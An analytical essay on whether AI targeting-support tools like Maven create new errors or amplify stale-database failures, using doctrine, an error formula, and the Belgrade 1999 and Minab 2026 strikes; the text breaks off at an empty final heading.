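# Do AI decision-support tools create new kinds of targeting error, or amplify old ones?

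## How a site becomes a target, and what would count as a new kind of failure

Decision-support tools are computer programs that gather, summarise, rank or recommend, while a person makes the decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces them back to the 1970s, when they ran on elaborate decision trees. Many now contain artificial intelligence, meaning models trained on large amounts of data instead of programmed rule by rule. Armed forces use these tools to sort intelligence and to help choose what to attack. The main one in the United States is Palantir's Maven Smart System (Maven), which the military uses to combine intelligence and manage targets.

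The argument over such tools intensified on 28 February 2026, when a US missile strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, that US databases still listed as a military site. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. Critics of the tools, some of them quoted in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), fear that officers rely on what the software shows them and that human approval becomes a formality. Both accounts can be true of the same strike, since the first concerns where the error began and the second concerns why nobody stopped it.

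### From a building to a target

In US practice, targeting means choosing targets, ranking them and matching a response to each. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides it into six phases, some of which may overlap. The commander sets objectives. Staff develop and rank possible targets, and specialists work out which weapons would have the desired effect and what harm they might do nearby. The commander then decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result. The second phase includes establishing what a building is and most of the checks that could correct a mistake about it.

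The process begins when someone nominates a site. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) lists what an analyst must then record. The analyst first enters a name, an identification number, a location and a code for the site's function. A second round adds a physical description that distinguishes the site from its neighbours, an account of what happens there, its importance to the enemy, the expected effect of losing it, and the sources. Together these details form the target record, the database entry that sets out what a site is, where it is and why forces may attack it. The sources show the record's provenance, meaning where each piece of information came from, when, and how sure its source was.

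In 2016, only accounts with the right permission could change entries in the controlled section of the main database. An analyst without that permission who spotted a new wall on a satellite photograph had to send in a change request.

Once colleagues have reviewed the draft for completeness, the site becomes a candidate target and the command can ask the intelligence agencies to vet it. The four standard participants are the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which handles satellite imagery and maps) and the National Security Agency (which intercepts communications). Each votes on whether the record describes the site correctly, and abstains if it has no intelligence of its own. The agencies normally have ten working days for a batch of about 20 targets, or 48 hours if the command can show urgency.

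The 2018 doctrine lets commanders skip vetting, though the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against it. The doctrine directs vetting at sites with a high risk of misidentification or of mixed civilian and military use, because vetting every target would overstretch the agencies. But a site that looks plainly military in the records will seem low-risk, so it is the least likely to get an outside review, even if the records are wrong.

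Staff also compare the candidate with the no-strike list, which names protected sites, such as schools and hospitals, that forces must not attack. While developing the record, they note any protected sites nearby. If they know of none, they enter "none identified at this time", no matter how long they searched. The list protects only the sites that somebody has added to it. Suppose a barracks has become a school and nobody has recorded the change. The target record is then stale, meaning that it was once right, or people thought it was, but it no longer matches the site. The school is also missing from the no-strike list, so staff won't find it by comparing the two.

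The next step is validation, a legal and operational review. A legal adviser gives an opinion on whether an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, and a general, an admiral or someone acting for them decides. This happens twice, first to add the target to the lists for planning and again to clear it for attack. The 2016 standards assign the check on accuracy to vetting, not validation, so a command that skips vetting sends its lawyers a description that no outside agency has tested.

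A validated target may then stay on a list for a long time. According to Albergotti, the US list that probably included the Minab compound goes back decades. Analysts must keep the list current, and each command limits how old the supporting intelligence may be. Once the intelligence passes that limit, the target comes off the list and must be vetted and validated again. Before then, the Joint Chiefs of Staff call for new vetting only when someone has observed a significant change in the site's function, so a change that nobody observes does not trigger it.

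Shortly before the strike, staff check again whether the target still serves the commander's objectives and whether its location is accurate. For planned targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe this check as confirming earlier decisions, though it can lead to a change or a cancellation. According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers go over a target 24 to 48 hours beforehand and, if something looks odd, send it for a computer comparison of satellite images. The comparison therefore happens only if a reviewer first notices something, and a reviewer who has only the current photograph and an outdated description has little reason to.

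### Targets that move or turn up suddenly

All of this concerns planned targeting, which the military calls deliberate targeting. US forces use dynamic targeting, usually within the current 24 hours, for targets that move, such as missile launchers, and for those nobody knew about the day before. A sensor detects an object, and operators identify it, locate it precisely and keep it in view. They check the law, the no-strike list and other restrictions, choose a weapon, strike, and assess the damage. A single aircraft with both sensors and weapons can do nearly all of this itself, with a much shorter approval process. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general rigour as in planned targeting but accept that the description of the target may be less detailed.

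The two routes tend to fail in different ways. With a planned target, the danger is that people trust an old record. With a fleeting target, there may be hardly any record, and the danger is that a person or program misreads current sensor data. This difference matters for the dispute because, according to Albergotti, the military's AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving objects and does less for fixed sites already on a list. Evidence that an image model confuses trucks with launchers does little to explain how a school stayed on a list of bases. The routes can overlap, though, because a known site that was not in the day's plan can also go through the fast route with its old record.

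### Where Maven enters

Maven grew out of a Pentagon project, begun in 2017, that used AI to search drone video for possible targets. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has pieced together how it works today in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The wider Maven programme includes image-recognition models, and Maven Smart System is the platform that displays their results, along with much else. A Pentagon official told a conference that more than 100,000 people were using the platform by September 2026, twice as many as in January (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

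Maven's basic function is to merge data. At Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024, a figure that CSIS takes from the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project. It puts radar, satellite and drone images, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Previously, staff worked across eight or nine systems and moved findings between them by hand. They could mistype a coordinate with each transfer, so merging may well remove some errors. But it also puts ten-year-old database entries on the same screen as drone video taken that morning, and the two can look equally current unless the display shows their dates.

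Maven also uses image-recognition models to label satellite or drone pictures. The models draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a target, and analysts confirm or reject the label. The labels are used mainly in dynamic targeting, although they can also become evidence in a planned target's record.

Accounts differ on what Maven ranks. In the public demonstrations that CSIS describes, a user picks a target and the software proposes aircraft or other means of striking it, ranked by time, distance and fuel. Albergotti reports that it can also suggest targets, and Klare reports that commanders can have it generate lists of targets and rank them by strategic importance. A poor ranking of aircraft wastes fuel or time, but a ranking of sites determines which records a commander sees first, and a stale record with an impressive description could rank high.

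Since late 2024 Maven has also included a language model, an AI system that produces text, which staff use to search, summarise and draft intelligence. The model was Anthropic's Claude until a contract dispute in 2026 led the Pentagon to order its removal. Users can ask questions about documents they upload, set up assistants that draw on their organisation's information, and build further functions without writing code. A former technical chief of the project told Manson that language models can also take in thousands of image detections and look for patterns over time. Language models matter particularly for planned targeting because so much of a target record is prose.

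Much of this rests on thin public evidence. The 2018 doctrine is public, and so are the 2016 standards, which were marked "official use only" until they appeared online, as Aftergood reported in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (2016). Officials have shown parts of Maven on stage and on video. But the details of its language-model tools come largely from unpublished Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed, and a 2023 Palantir demonstration showed features that the company was still planning. The Pentagon has not released its full investigation of the Minab strike, as The New Indian Express noted in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026). Accounts of Maven give the numbers of users, data sources and targets, but not the most useful figures, which are how often its output is wrong and how often reviewers notice.

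### Counting wrong strikes

Three terms help to keep the dispute in order. An inherited error is a mistake already in the data before the tool handles it. A tool-made error is a mistake that was not in the data and that the tool introduces. Amplification means that an inherited error does more harm, because more cases pass through or because people catch fewer mistakes. A simple formula connects them:

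**wrong strikes = N × [s × (1 − c) + a × (1 − d)]**

- *N* is the number of sites that go through the process.
- *s* is the share of those sites with an inherited error serious enough to make a strike wrong.
- *c* is the catch rate for inherited errors: the share of them that review stops before anyone acts.
- *a* is the share of sites with a tool-made error of the same seriousness.
- *d* is the catch rate for tool-made errors.

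The first product inside the brackets represents inherited errors that pass review, and the second represents tool-made errors that do. Amplification raises *N* or lowers *c*. A new source of error makes *a* greater than zero. A useful tool raises *c* or lowers *s*, for instance by finding stale records before anyone nominates the site. The formula assumes that no site has both kinds of error and that forces strike every site that passes review. It counts strikes rather than deaths, and a single strike may kill nobody or a hundred people.

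Some invented numbers give a feel for it.

| Case | N | s | c | a | d | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, no tool | 1,000 | 2% | 90% | 0 | – | 2 |
| Twice as many sites | 2,000 | 2% | 90% | 0 | – | 4 |
| Weaker review | 1,000 | 2% | 80% | 0 | – | 4 |
| Twice as many sites and weaker review | 2,000 | 2% | 80% | 0 | – | 8 |
| The same, with tool-made errors | 2,000 | 2% | 80% | 0.5% | 60% | 12 |
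| Better records, ten times as many sites | 10,000 | 1% | 90% | 0 | – | 10 |

If the catch rate falls from 90 to 80 percent, the number of wrong strikes doubles, because the share of bad records that gets through rises from 10 to 20 percent. In the last row, the tool has halved the share of bad records and each strike is less likely to be wrong than before, but there are five times as many wrong strikes. Someone who defends the tool by citing its error rate and someone who criticizes it by citing the number of dead may both be using correct figures.

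Some cases are hard to classify. An omission from a summary, for example, can produce either kind of error, depending on what is left out. If the summary omits the date of a source and the reader takes an old report for a new one, the underlying mistake is inherited and the tool has lowered *c*. If it omits the word "possibly" and so presents a guess as fact, the tool has created the error, because the false statement was not in the data.

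A positive *a* also does not settle whether an error is new in kind. Human analysts misread photographs and drop caveats too, so the fair comparison is between the tool and the manual step it replaces. To call a failure new in kind, one would want to see a mechanism that the older way of working did not have.

### Three positions

One view is that the tools only pass on old errors, so *a* is close to zero and *c* is unchanged. Palantir took roughly this view in a statement to Bloomberg, which the Hindustan Times relayed in *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, saying that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The view is fairly strong for planned targets, since the mistaken record may be older than the software. Albergotti goes further and argues that a machine could have found the school with an internet search. But showing that an error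 was inherited does not establish anything about *N* or *c*, and he himself accepts that automation could repeat deadly errors at scale. As for *c*, officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that some staff had expected Maven to flag dated intelligence. A reviewer who checks less because the software seems to be checking will catch less, even if the software works as promised. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning, even when other available evidence contradicts it.

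Others hold that the tools add errors of their own. Wood and colleagues give possible examples. A face-recognition system can match the wrong person, and a program that analyzes intercepted speech can flag a harmless local expression as suspicious because its training did not cover the dialect. They add that a tool that merely processes intelligence can make the same mistake as one that nominates targets, and that the two cases differ in how much depends on the output. It is hard to deny that *a* is above zero, since no classifier is perfect. It is much harder to say how large *a* is and whether reviewers catch these errors more or less often than inherited ones, and the case for alarm depends on both.

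The third position accepts that the added failures are real but denies that they have much to do with AI. People deferred to computers long before computers could learn. When Wood and colleagues discuss how decision-support systems distort judgment, they put the "AI" in "AI decision support" in brackets because older rule-based systems have the same effect. They conclude, however, that critics should name the particular system they mean, since an objection to one often fails against another. By that standard, "automation" is as loose a word as "AI". A better test is to imagine a plain rule-based program doing the same job. A reviewer who trusts the screen too much would trust that program too much as well. A keyword search may miss a document, but unlike a language model, it cannot compose a sentence that appears in none of them. This difference affects the remedy, because more time for review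 and dates on every entry would help with any software, whereas an invented sentence calls for limits on where staff may use a language model at all.

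## How target records go out of date, and wrong strikes made without AI

A target record describes a site as an analyst last saw it, and it does not change when the site does. Factories, depots and barracks can change use within months or years, and *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) notes that schools and hospitals have sometimes occupied former military sites. The record then stays wrong until somebody looks again, understands the change and enters it in the right database, and any of these steps can fail even when no AI is involved.

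### Why reviews fall behind

Targets are supposed to come off the list once the intelligence on them is too old, but practice can be looser. In Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former senior defence official said that specialists designate a building years in advance, with several layers of oversight, but that nobody necessarily reviews the entry again until someone considers a strike.

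Target entries tend to be older for countries that have had less attention. In the mid-2010s some targeting data for Syria, long a low priority, turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, according to a former intelligence official in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Staff worked double shifts and weekends to update the entries by hand. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, the agencies began updating several thousand outdated targets there with new satellite pictures and other intelligence. The critical ones took more than a year. If a war starts with only a few months' notice, much of such a backlog remains.

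Analysts who lack the time to update every target record must choose which to update first. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), citing CNN, reports that before the 2026 war with Iran, analysts started with mobile and higher-threat sites and left fixed ones for later. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Updating mobile and higher-threat sites first makes sense for protecting one's own forces, since a missile launcher that has moved can still fire. But it leaves the oldest data on buildings, whose occupants may have changed since the records were made.

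Even when somebody notices a change, it may never reach the record. The Los Angeles Times' sources said that at least two of the systems analysts use to write remarks on satellite images have had no connection to the official targeting database. The people who develop targets may therefore never see an analyst's correct note, as happened with a 2019 remark about the school in Minab. Later reviews may not catch the error either, because a reviewer can put a new date on an outdated entry without looking at the site. A letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) complains that the military went on revalidating the school as a target after the 2019 remark.

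### The old database and its replacement

The official database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and belongs to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Defense Intelligence* (2020) that people still updated MIDB records largely by hand, that the database lacked room for all the information forces needed, and that it could not use machine learning. Hundreds of intelligence, planning and operations tools connect to it, so one stale entry can appear in many programs at once. A user who finds the same description in several of them may mistake the repetition for confirmation.

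The GAO also describes a division of labour that helps explain how corrections can fail to reach target records. Organisations it calls producers create the authoritative records, while others, such as the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, contribute source material. A contributor may know that a building has changed, but the record changes only when a producer acts on that knowledge.

In 2018 the DIA began work on a successor to MIDB, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS). The agency planned for MARS to automate much of the data intake, detect anomalies and include publicly available information, which MIDB does not contain. Public information matters especially for civilian sites, because a school is more likely to have a website than to appear in an intercepted message. The DIA released a first module, for infrastructure, in May 2020. The two systems were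 to run side by side during the changeover, and the agency planned no significant upgrades to MIDB.

The Los Angeles Times reports that MARS, the replacement for MIDB, is years behind schedule, and that a non-public targeting doctrine the Pentagon revised in April 2026 still names MIDB as the authoritative source. The doctrine also states that for the many systems involved in targeting "no single interoperable solution has emerged". So the armed forces have kept relying on a database that its owner had decided not to modernise.

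A newer database does not by itself make the records in it more current. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, which also draws on CNN, reports that the outdated intelligence on Iran came from both MIDB and MARS. The targeting systems flagged some of these records as old and in need of review, but CNN's sources said commanders approved some strikes anyway. If they are right, knowing that a record is old is not enough to stop a strike, and someone must also have the time and the duty to act on the warning.

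### The condition of the no-strike list

The no-strike list can catch an outdated target record only if it contains information the record lacks. But the 2026 doctrine describes MIDB as the national database for target lists and no-strike lists, so one missed update can affect both.

Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024, said in the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* that people who worked with the list knew it was out of date. Congress had directed the center's creation in 2022, and its tasks included updating the no-strike lists. According to Bryant, that work stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the center's staff. It is less clear how far the work had progressed, since Madhani, Frankel and colleagues (2026) say only, in *Clarification*, that a Pentagon office was discussing an update.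 Neither account estimates how many protected sites are missing.

George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained this neglect in 1999 when he testified to Congress about the recent US bombing of a foreign embassy. He said intelligence databases exist "to catalog targets not non-targets". Military sites came first because they endanger US forces, and foreign embassies got little attention.

### Belgrade, 1999

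On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They killed three Chinese journalists and injured 20 members of staff. The crew made no mistake, and the bombs landed where they were aimed.

Three senior officials explained the error that summer. Pickering gave the State Department's account to the Chinese government in *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999). Tenet's testimony is in the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). Hamre spoke for the Pentagon in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* (1999).

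The CIA had meant to hit the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, an agency involved in Yugoslav military purchasing. Its officers knew the street address, 2 Bulevar Umetnosti in New Belgrade, but satellite-guided bombs need coordinates. In mid-April they consulted two commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None marked the headquarters or showed the embassy at its new site. The 1997 map showed the embassy in its former district and an unnamed building at the new site.

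An intelligence officer then estimated the position by a method that the US military teaches for finding distant points in the field:

1. The officer picked out three buildings with known addresses, namely the Hyatt hotel, the Intercontinental hotel and the Serbian Socialist Party's headquarters. All three stood about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti.
2. The officer drew parallel lines on the 1997 map that ran through these addresses and crossed Bulevar Umetnosti.
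3. The officer carried the house numbers along the lines, on the assumption that Bulevar Umetnosti had the same numbers at the same points.

The third step works only if parallel streets share one numbering scheme, keep odd and even numbers on the same sides and continue the sequence where a street changes its name. Several of these assumptions were wrong, and the procedure led to the embassy, about 300 metres from the real headquarters.

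A correct entry for the embassy would still have exposed the mistake. The Chinese had moved there in 1996, but every intelligence agency and Pentagon database that listed their embassy had the old address, about four miles away. The new address was in the phone book, US officials had visited the building several times, and a 1997 report mentioned the correct address in passing, but nobody had entered it in any of the databases used for targeting.

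The nomination then went through a series of checks.

| Check | What reviewers looked at | Why they missed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Three meetings at the CIA | The nomination as a whole | Nobody explained or questioned how the officer had located the building |
| Search for protected sites | The coordinates, against several databases | All of them had the embassy at its old address |
| Satellite images | The look of the building and its surroundings | They showed no flags, seals or other markings |
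| European Command's database review | The coordinates in the target file, against those in the database | A mapping analyst had put the same location into the database, so the check was circular |
| Approval by senior officers | Military value and likely damage | They took the location for granted, and the file did not say how the CIA had found it |
| Review outside the Defense Department | Nothing | By mistake, the file never went there |

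One intelligence officer, whose job had nothing to do with the target, did notice the mistake when he came across the nomination by chance and remembered that the headquarters stood a block away. On 4 May he telephoned the task force in Naples, and that evening he found information that supported his memory. He did not manage to pass it on before he left for a training course on 6 May. When he returned on the afternoon of 7 May, he learned that the building was on the list for that night. He could not reach his first contact, and another officer in Naples told him that the bomber was already on its way. He did not suspect that the building was an embassy, and people in Europe later said they had understood him to mean that it might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target.

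In the Belgrade strike, an officer worked out the false coordinates by hand, and no database had contained them before. The inherited error was the embassy's old address, which disabled the check that should have caught the officer's mistake. Many people remember Belgrade as the case of the outdated map, and Orenstein cites it that way, but this sequence supports Tenet's view that they give the map too much weight. At Minab, by contrast, the stale entry was the target record itself.

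Belgrade also shows that people can remove uncertainty from a record without software. The officer's method gave an approximate position, but the file contained no warning of this, so every later reader took the position as exact. In Tenet's words, the error "took on the mantle of fact". Hamre believed that senior officers would have questioned the location if the file had described the method, and suggested that future files describe it.

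The multiple checks gave little protection because they relied on the same sources. If three reviewers each miss 20 percent of errors and work independently, all three will miss the same error in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent of cases. If they all consult the same faulty database, all three will miss any error that the database conceals. Pickering acknowledged that the agencies had not built the target and no-strike databases independently, so the old address had passed from one to another. The doubting officer was useful because he drew on his own memory rather than those databases.

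All of this evidence comes from the government that dropped the bombs. Pickering was also trying to convince China that the attack was not a plot, and he spoke before investigators had finished their interviews. The three accounts agree closely, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they draw on the same inquiries. They are more credible because they are specific and embarrassing. A government inventing a cover story would have little need to say it had failed to find an embassy in the phone book.

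Hamre also gave rare figures on how often such errors happen. US and allied forces attacked more than 900 targets in 78 days, and he knew of no other case in which planners had put a legitimate target in the wrong building. That is an error rate of about 0.1 percent, and Hamre said that the system had worked for 99.9 percent of targets. He was probably overstating its accuracy. He counted 30 incidents of unintended damage, and for 14 of them the Pentagon had not yet established whether people or equipment were to blame. A mistaken strike on an embassy is also discovered by the next morning, whereas one on an ordinary office block might have passed as a success. *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (Los Angeles Times, 1999) reported that the embassy strike came from the only target the CIA picked in the whole campaign, so the one nomination that the agency assembled alone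 was wrong.

Officials promised that the agencies would report every embassy that moved, speed up critical database updates and give database upkeep a higher priority. Tenet acknowledged that it had lacked priority because managers saw it as unrewarding and often cut it first when resources were tight. The GAO's findings 21 years later suggest that the promises had limited effect.

### Kunduz, Kabul and the share of misidentification

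Perfect databases would not have prevented every such disaster. In October 2015 a US strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killed at least 42 people. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, attributes both to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret facts to fit what one already believes or wants. The operators' main error was to take ambiguous information as evidence of a legitimate target, and a more recent MIDB entry would not have corrected it.

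The two strikes were part of a wider pattern of misidentification. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. The Kosovo figures are consistent with this but much less precise. Of Hamre's 30 incidents, ten involved civilians killed in strikes on the right target, two came from mechanical faults, and four, including the embassy strike, hit the wrong target. The other 14 are unexplained, so misidentification could account for anywhere between 13 and 60 percent of the total.

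The Afghan finding gives a sense of how much there is to gain from better identification, but it is little evidence about databases. It counts incidents rather than deaths, and "misidentification" covers both a farmer whom a drone crew takes for a fighter and a school that a database lists as a barracks. Those two errors need different remedies. It is a misuse of the figure to cite it as evidence that stale records cause half of the harm or that image recognition would prevent half.

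The same research found that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. This counts against the idea that every additional check necessarily reduces military effectiveness. It doesn't prove that caution causes success, since better intelligence would both reduce civilian harm and make missions more likely to succeed.

### Would it have happened anyway?

One can make a strong case from this history that AI is beside the point. Planners in 1999 had no language model and no software that ranked targets, and they still bombed an embassy after half a dozen checks. Every weakness that people now associate with Minab was already present in 1999: an old entry, a correction that stayed in the wrong place, a no-strike list with the same gap as the other databases, and reviewers who compared a record with itself. The building in Minab had become a school by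 2016, a year before the Pentagon started the project that led to Maven. Without the software, the entry would still have been wrong, and a planner working by hand would have found the same entry. On this view, which is close to that of Albergotti's sources, blaming AI is harmful because it draws attention away from databases that officials promised to fix a generation ago.

Much of this is right. The Belgrade strike alone shows that bad data and weak review are enough to cause a disaster, so a strike like the one in Minab could happen without AI. The practical advice is also sound, because a correct record would have protected the school whatever software the planners used.

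Belgrade, Kunduz and Kabul show that wrong strikes happened before AI tools arrived, but not that the tools made no difference. Showing that a tool is harmless would require knowing that the number of sites (*N*) and the catch rate (*c*) in the formula for wrong strikes stayed the same after its introduction, and none of these cases compares strikes before and after a tool was introduced. All three cases are also failures, so they cannot show how many bad nominations reviewers used to stop, a number that a tool might lower or raise.

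Crootof blames the Pentagon for a bad decision process, but she also writes that AI can magnify old sources of error and create new ones. Her position is often different from what her title suggests. Her two claims are compatible, because a department that chose its software can be wholly to blame for a strike the software made more likely.

Other critics describe how a tool might lower the catch rate. Orenstein suggests that if a system such as Maven took in old DIA entries without verifying them, it may have "laundered" the error by giving it an air of analytical confidence. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI sped faulty intelligence into operations and left fewer chances to verify it. An internal US report blamed the Minab strike on human error, but Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School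 Strike* replies that one cannot cleanly separate human error from systems that shape how people handle intelligence. These mechanisms are plausible, but neither these critics nor the tools' defenders have measured the catch rate with and without the tool.

The case of the officer who doubted the Belgrade target shows why AI tools could make such errors either more or less likely. He saw the nomination by accident, knew something that was not in the databases, and had three days to raise his doubts. A tool that shortens those three days to a few hours, or reduces the number of people who see a file, makes it less likely that someone will catch the error in time. But his doubts got lost in missed telephone calls, a problem that software can solve. A shared platform could also put the file before more people who know the city, and let one of them attach a warning that every later reader sees.

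There is at least some evidence that the number of sites (*N*) has changed. NATO took 78 days to hit its 900 targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours against Iran, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. Software is only one possible reason for that pace. Whatever the cause, harm may grow faster than the number of sites. A stale record does no harm while its site is too unimportant to attack. As planners work further down the list, they reach the sites whose records analysts update last, so the share of stale records (*s*) may rise along with *N*.

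An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 1 percent of the 100 most important records are stale, that 5 percent of the next 900 are, and that review catches 90 percent of the stale records in both groups. Attacking the first 100 sites would produce 0.1 wrong strikes on average. Attacking all 1,000 would produce 4.6, or 46 times as many for ten times the targets, even though no tool introduced an error and the reviewers were just as careful.

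## The Minab school strike: what is known about each step

On the morning of Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. According to the Associated Press, bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and the school's staff were calling parents to fetch their children. The provincial governor said the strike came at about 10:45, but in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), one father said he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting at the door when the attack began. A UN fact-finding mission counted two cruise missiles, but the Associated Press could not verify how many weapons hit the school itself.

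The best-supported death tolls run from 156 to 168. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's final count as 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. The UN mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name and estimates the total at 157 to 168. Iranian officials initially said at least 175 people had died. Some outlets cite Iranian state media as reporting that 168 children and 14 adults died, a total of 182. However, the Associated Press says state media gave 168 as the total, so the 182 figure may come from a misreading.

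President Trump at first blamed Iran, but videos from Minab show Tomahawk missiles, which Iran does not have. In June he said that "mistakes are made", and soon afterwards that he did not think the United States had carried out the strike, although US investigators had concluded by March that it had.

### An unpublished investigation

Within a week of the strike, the military had finished the first two stages of its damage assessment, which pointed to US responsibility. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen's July report for CNN, says that by early July nobody had ordered the usual third stage, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence. A US official told CNN that a separate investigation, under a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace that stage, but CNN's sources said the two could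 have run side by side. CNN also reported that the general submitted a first version of the investigation in April and that Central Command kept it for further review.

In October senior Pentagon officials planned to hold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon had still not announced its findings in late November, according to ABNA's *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?* (2026).

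Almost everything known about the decisions inside the US military comes from officials who spoke anonymously. The UN mission published its findings in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime and concluded that the failure to update the targeting database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department dismissed the report as not credible.

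### The building and its record

The school building once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) Navy. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence went up between the school and the base between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field and blue and pink walls appeared. The Washington Post dated the wall to 2015 and found a play area in Google Earth images from as early as 2017. This step has the best evidence of any, because several newsrooms checked the images separately and anyone else can check them too.

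The school still had ties to the Guard after the wall was built. The Associated Press found that it was one of more than 30 schools of the same name for families close to the Guard or other state institutions, and that some pupils were the children of officers at the base. Those ties did not make the school a lawful target, but they could have made an old entry linking the address to the Guard look less outdated than it was.

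The evidence for the analyst's 2019 note, which never reached the official targeting database, is fairly strong. A US official, separate from the Los Angeles Times' sources, told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before. According to press reports summarised in a letter from 25 senators to the Pentagon (U.S. Senate, 2026), staff reviewed the site several more times in later years without changing the database. No published account explains what those reviewers looked at.

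The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a New York Times report that the planners' imagery was seven years old. An image from 2019 would already have shown the wall, the separate entrance and the play area. If the report is right, the imagery's age does not explain the error, and the later reviews are harder to excuse. Somebody either did not look closely or let the label shape how they read the image.

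Sources disagree about what that label was. According to The New York Times, the DIA's coding marked the building as a military target when it reached Central Command, and officers there then worked out the coordinates. Bloomberg's sources say the records listed an IRGC facility. In March, one person told The Washington Post that the building had been listed as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area and did not know whether the missile had hit the wrong building. An entry for an IRGC facility would be a stale record. A "factory" entry would suggest that someone had assigned the building a separate function, perhaps wrongly, and a mix-up with the depot would be an error of location, as in Belgrade. The later and better-informed reports support the stale-record explanation.

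The neglect of this entry fits the DIA's priorities. The New York Times reports that the agency had concentrated on China, North Korea and Iran's missiles, and had paid less attention to Iran's navy. According to Opinio Juris's summary of a Sky documentary, a former DIA analyst said that the agency had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran, and that its leaders considered this acceptable. This is one man's testimony, but it agrees with what others have said about the database.

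### The warnings and the rush

According to Cohen, senior commanders approved the strike that hit the school, among others, despite warnings about old intelligence. Two of his sources said that the commanders did so for "expediency" and that the decision directly contributed to the strike. Many outlets have repeated the story, but they all rely on CNN's three sources, so their reports are not independent confirmation. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the story.

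The warnings concerned the age of the intelligence. They did not identify the building as a school or indicate that the record was wrong. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, so similar warnings probably appeared on many entries. A commander who wanted to start the war on schedule could not easily delay every target with a warning, and such common warnings would have given little help in choosing which targets to delay. People may have seen the warnings and taken them for routine, which could explain Bloomberg's finding that confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout the process.

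Bloomberg, as relayed by The New Indian Express, attributes the schedule to the collapse of negotiations with Iran shortly before the attack. Staff then had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. Three people familiar with vetting told The Washington Post that older targets may not have been vetted again. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command asked the intelligence agencies to vet the targets at all. One former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip that step on the first day of a campaign.

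The amount of time planners had is open to dispute. The senators point out that the administration spent weeks planning the war, and the Israeli military has said that the two countries put "thousands of hours" into their target lists. Planners also added hundreds of sites in the last weeks, though it is unclear whether the school was among them. Weeks of preparation can still leave only a few days for review if planners spend most of the time adding targets rather than checking old ones.

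### The missing civilian-harm review

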